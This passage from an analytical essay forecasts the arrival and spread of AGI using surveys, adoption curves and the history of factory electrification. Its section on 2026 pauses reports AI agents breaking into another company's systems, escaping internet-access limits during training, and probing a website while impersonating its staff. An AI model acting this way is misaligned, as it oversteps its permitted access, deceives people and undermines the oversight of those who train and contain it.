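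The total also depends on how the ability scores are combined. Adding them up lets strength in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines the same ten scores using a formula that penalises imbalance, and gets about 24% for GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a form of amnesia. They recommend looking at the whole profile of scores.

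A forecast based on the score is therefore mostly a forecast of when developers will solve continual learning. 80,000 Hours observes that a new source of progress has appeared every year or two, but that more fundamental advances, such as the transformer, come about once a decade. If continual learning needs only a smaller advance, Khoja's dates are plausible. If it needs a fundamental one, and these arrive at random once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one is 63% by the end of 2036 and 75% by the end of 2040. Even then, that advance might not be the one that solves continual learning.

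Developers may also get by without a solution. They already give models very long inputs, such as a company's entire code, to make up for what the models can't remember. Hendrycks and colleagues think this will fail for work that builds up over days or weeks, because it takes a lot of computation and overloads the model's attention. The amount of computation varies by model, however. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the delay before GPT-5.6 begins to answer grows with the square of the input's length, so ten times as much text means about 100 times the wait. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the delay grows nearly in proportion to the length.

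Past claims that AI lacks some ability have a poor record. In 2012 Hector Levesque proposed sentences with ambiguous pronouns as a test of real understanding, and GPT-4 could solve them. Early in 2025 Claude was terrible at *Pokémon* video games, but a later version finished one in 50 hours using only the picture on the screen. 80,000 Hours concludes that it has been risky to predict that deep learning will fall short.

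This record is a reason to doubt claims that AI will never gain a particular ability. It is less useful for predicting when the remaining abilities will appear, because most of the abilities gained so far involve tasks with quick, checkable answers, which suit current training methods. Learning a job over several months is not that kind of task, and 80,000 Hours still listed it among AI's biggest weaknesses in October 2026.

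### Pauses in 2026

Even when developers know how to go faster, they may choose not to. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming products for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

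These pauses were short compared with the uncertainty in any AGI forecast. OpenAI's safety problems didn't keep a stronger model off the market for long. Epoch AI published its test of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1.

A longer slowdown would probably need several companies or a government to act. Dario Amodei called for one in September and has since proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which doesn't limit the speed of development. Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The United States and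 China also agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

Further incidents could change this. Epoch AI reported that AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff in October, during another organisation's safety evaluation, but reached no private data. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents of this kind, and more capable agents can do more damage. A serious pause may therefore become more likely as AGI gets closer, and it would be most likely to make the earliest forecasts wrong.

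### What a delay does to a forecast

Many of the forecasts above, including the AI Futures Project's, leave out the possibility of a pause. The next table shows how a delay would change two invented forecasts made at the end of 2026, with medians of 2030 and 2040. Both use the wide lognormal curve from Ben's example (*s* = 1). The delay begins at once and stops all progress.

| Forecast | Median | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2040 |
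|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no delay | 2030 | 50% | 82% | 89% |
| Early, one year | 2031 | 39% | 79% | 88% |
| Early, two years | 2032 | 24% | 76% | 86% |
| Late, no delay | 2040 | 11% | 37% | 50% |
| Late, one year | 2041 | 6% | 33% | 47% |
| Late, two years | 2042 | 3% | 29% | 44% |

A two-year delay halves the early forecaster's chance of AGI by 2030 but takes only six percentage points off the chance by 2036. It takes eight points off the late forecaster's chance of AGI within ten years. Since a delay isn't certain, the adjustment should be smaller. With a 25% chance of a two-year pause, the late forecaster's ten-year chance falls from 37% to 35%.

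If the early forecaster thought there was a 10% chance of a worldwide ban lasting beyond 2036, their probability of AGI within ten years would fall from 82% to 74%, slightly lower than if a two-year delay were certain.

An unintended delay would have the same effect as a deliberate one. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and cut off new AI chips, perhaps for a couple of years, leaving developers to work with the chips they already had.

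The delay to AGI could be shorter or longer than the pause. If only one company stopped, its rivals would continue, so the first AGI would be delayed only by the length of that company's lead. If every company stopped training but kept building data centres, they would have more computing power when they resumed and could make up some of the lost time.

A pause could also delay AGI by longer than the pause itself if it took up the years when resources are growing fastest. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is six years away at today's pace and expects the pace to halve from 2030. Without a pause, AGI would arrive at the end of 2035. If all progress stopped in 2027 and 2028 and the limits on chips still arrived on schedule, only one fast year would be left, and AGI would arrive four years later, at the end of 2039.

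## From a first system to widespread use

A pause or a shortage of chips would delay the first AGI. The stronger version of the 2040 claim is that AGI will be "pervasive" by then, which Winston's own words don't support. That would involve a second delay after one company has a working system, while hospitals, law firms, warehouses and ministries adopt it and use it enough to change how they work. Elon University canvassed experts about this outcome but produced no date for it. The gap in the researcher surveys between HLMI and full automation of labour doesn't measure the second delay either, because both questions were about feasibility.

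### What holds back a machine that works

Cost per task will probably delay widespread use less than the other obstacles. The first system able to do a job may cost far more than the person who does it now. If prices fell at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a system that started at 100 times a worker's cost would match that cost in two to three years. A shortage of chips could keep the price high for longer, since many employers would want the system at once.

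A low price helps less when a firm has organized its work around people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the steps AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks, because earlier technology has already made them fast. At Anthropic, for example, human review now limits the gains from faster coding.

Regulation and liability can hold back a tool that already works. Doctors must consider malpractice claims, professional codes and the rules for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures predate much better models, though better models don't change who is liable for a mistake. Air traffic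 control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of not replacing it is enormous.

Automating physical jobs requires robots as well as software, and robots have to be built, while a program can be copied in seconds. An industry that made a million capable robots in its first year and doubled its output every year would need nearly seven years to make 100 million. Robots must also cope with rare situations, which the British magazine Prospect gives as the reason self-driving cars have taken far longer than their developers expected.

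### How factories adopted electricity

Economists often use the electrification of factories to study how a general-purpose technology spreads. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to it.

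Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. Devine (1983) thinks an American factory first used it to drive machinery in 1883, and *From Shafts to Wires* traces what happened next.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving factory machines | Typical use of electric motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | Turning the old shafts, or shorter ones for groups of machines |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | Driving groups of machines |
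| 1919 | Just over 53% | Driving groups, with single-machine motors spreading |
| 1929 | About 78% | Driving single machines |

The first motors saved little money because they replaced only the steam engine and left the shafts in place. Even large energy savings barely reduced total costs, since fuel made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. The main gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes and expand without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports of 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

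These gains took decades to appear in national figures. David (1990) imagined an observer in 1900 remarking that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that for about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital. The difference was more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, a surge that began 36 years after the first factory motor. Besides electricity, the end of mass immigration contributed to the surge by making labour more expensive, which pushed firms to use it better.

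David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines for electric motors, and utilities didn't become the main suppliers of factory power until the 1910s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who didn't. Its results suggest that adoption also had to wait for better power transmission and finance.

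Software avoids some of these delays. An office has no shafts to scrap, and a developer can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. But someone still has to figure out how to reorganize the work. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere for a similar reason. The comparison with factories is closest for robots, which firms will have to buy, install and fit into buildings designed for people.

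### How far today's AI has spread

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

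OpenAI then made GPT-5 switch to longer reasoning automatically, and use rose dramatically. A single product change can therefore remove some barriers to adoption, but reorganising a company is harder.

Estimates of how far AI has spread in the United States depend on what the surveys count. The figures for people come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The figures for firms come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a Census Bureau survey.

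| Who uses AI in the United States | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI for any purpose | May 2026 | 62% |
| People using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50% to 60% |

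Small firms pull the 18% down, because a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank. But the figure also makes AI use within firms look more extensive than it is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Across companies of all sizes, however, agents are still rare in any one type of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which draws on the same survey of 1,719 responses, reports that 12% of respondents are scaling agents in information technology, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

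Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents say AI has made them more productive, but 37% say it has contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. People may overestimate their own gains, or the time they save may not yet lead to more sales or lower costs. Factory owners who used electric motors to turn the old shafts had a similar experience.

### A curve through two points

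By July 2026, about 22% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey reported using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. If AI use follows this curve and *p* is the share of firms using it, then ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rises by the same amount every year.

That quantity rose from −1.52 at 18% to −1.27 at 22% in the eight months to July, an increase of 0.25, or about 0.38 a year. At 90% it is 2.20, which is 3.46 above the July value. At the same rate, the curve takes another 9.2 years to reach 90% of firms, in autumn 2035.

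Two points are too few for a precise date. The curve would reach 90% in late 2038 if the second figure had been 21%, and in late 2033 if it had been 23%. Errors of that size are quite possible, since the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the figure moving between 17% and 20% from December to May.

The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function, so earlier data can't simply be added to the series. Under the old question, according to Allen, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. A logistic curve starting from 18% in November and rising at that rate would reach 90% in about 2032.

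Adoption can also slow as it spreads. A forecaster in 1909 who fitted this type of curve to the electric share of factory power, using the shares for 1899 (5%) and 1909 (25%), would have predicted 93% by 1929, but the actual share was 78%.

The curve assumes that nearly every firm will eventually use AI, and it counts any use, so a firm with one employee drafting advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around agents. The curve also describes the adoption of today's AI. Firms might adopt AGI faster because it could do more, or more slowly because governments placed stricter limits on it.

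### Whether adoption must take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument for a long delay. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: developers create an ability, they build it into a useful product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the hardest to predict because it often requires many parties to act together.

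In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan defended this account against predictions of rapid, widespread job losses. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". One of his reasons is that people were using generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate is older than the current generation of agents, but time spent measures adoption better than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

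Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is little help in predicting when the first AGI will arrive. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly, so they say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how people judge their view. This makes the view hard to test with the evidence that changes most AGI forecasts. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, so "decades" shouldn't be read as a forecast that AGI will not be pervasive by 2040.

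The main objection is that AGI could do much of the work of its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AGI could by definition do the mental work of the engineers, trainers and lawyers who reorganise a business. It could also take over a remote employee's duties as they stand, leaving less to reorganise. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and that it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines took over mental work too.

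Newly founded firms could shorten the delay further. Devine notes that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, but a new plant could be designed around electricity. A company that uses AGI from the start has no old procedures to replace, though it still has to win customers from established firms, and in fields such as medicine it needs permission to operate.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This is convincing for court cases, clinical trials and legislation, which involve waiting for other people to decide, but less so for training staff or connecting old databases, where the delay comes mostly from a shortage of skilled labour. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

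Suppose adoption would take 15 years without help from AGI, with nine years spent on mental work and six on waiting for decisions, permits and construction. If AGI did the mental work ten times as fast, the nine years would shrink to about 11 months and the total to just under seven years. Making the AGI even faster would save at most another 11 months. The split between work and waiting is invented, but in any such case adoption would take at least as long as the waiting.

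### The latest start for widespread use by 2040

For AGI to be widely used by the end of 2040, the first system must arrive early enough to leave time for adoption. A three-year delay between the first system and widespread use allows little more than for the price to fall. Eight years is slightly longer than the delay in the invented example with AGI's help. Even 15 years is less than half of the 36 years between the first factory motor and the productivity surge.

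The table gives the latest possible arrival date for each delay and the chance of meeting it according to three forecasts. The percentages extend the curves fitted earlier to Metaculus's October forecast, the 2024 survey of AI researchers and the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and do not appear in any of the three sources.

| Delay | Latest arrival of the first system | Metaculus, general AI | Researchers, HLMI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI |
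|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | End of 2037 | 78% | 35% | 17% |
| 8 years | End of 2032 | 62% | 21% | 6% |
| 15 years | End of 2025 | Already past | Already past | Already past |

The same delay is more plausible for some of the three forecasts than for others. The Metaculus tests don't cover most jobs, so widespread use might come much later than three years after a system passes the tests. The definitions behind the other two forecasts include a limit on cost, which means much of the wait for lower prices would be over by the time either milestone was reached.

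If widespread use comes 15 years after the first system, even some people who think AGI already exists would expect widespread use only after 2040. Someone who dates AGI to the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for example, would expect it in September 2041.
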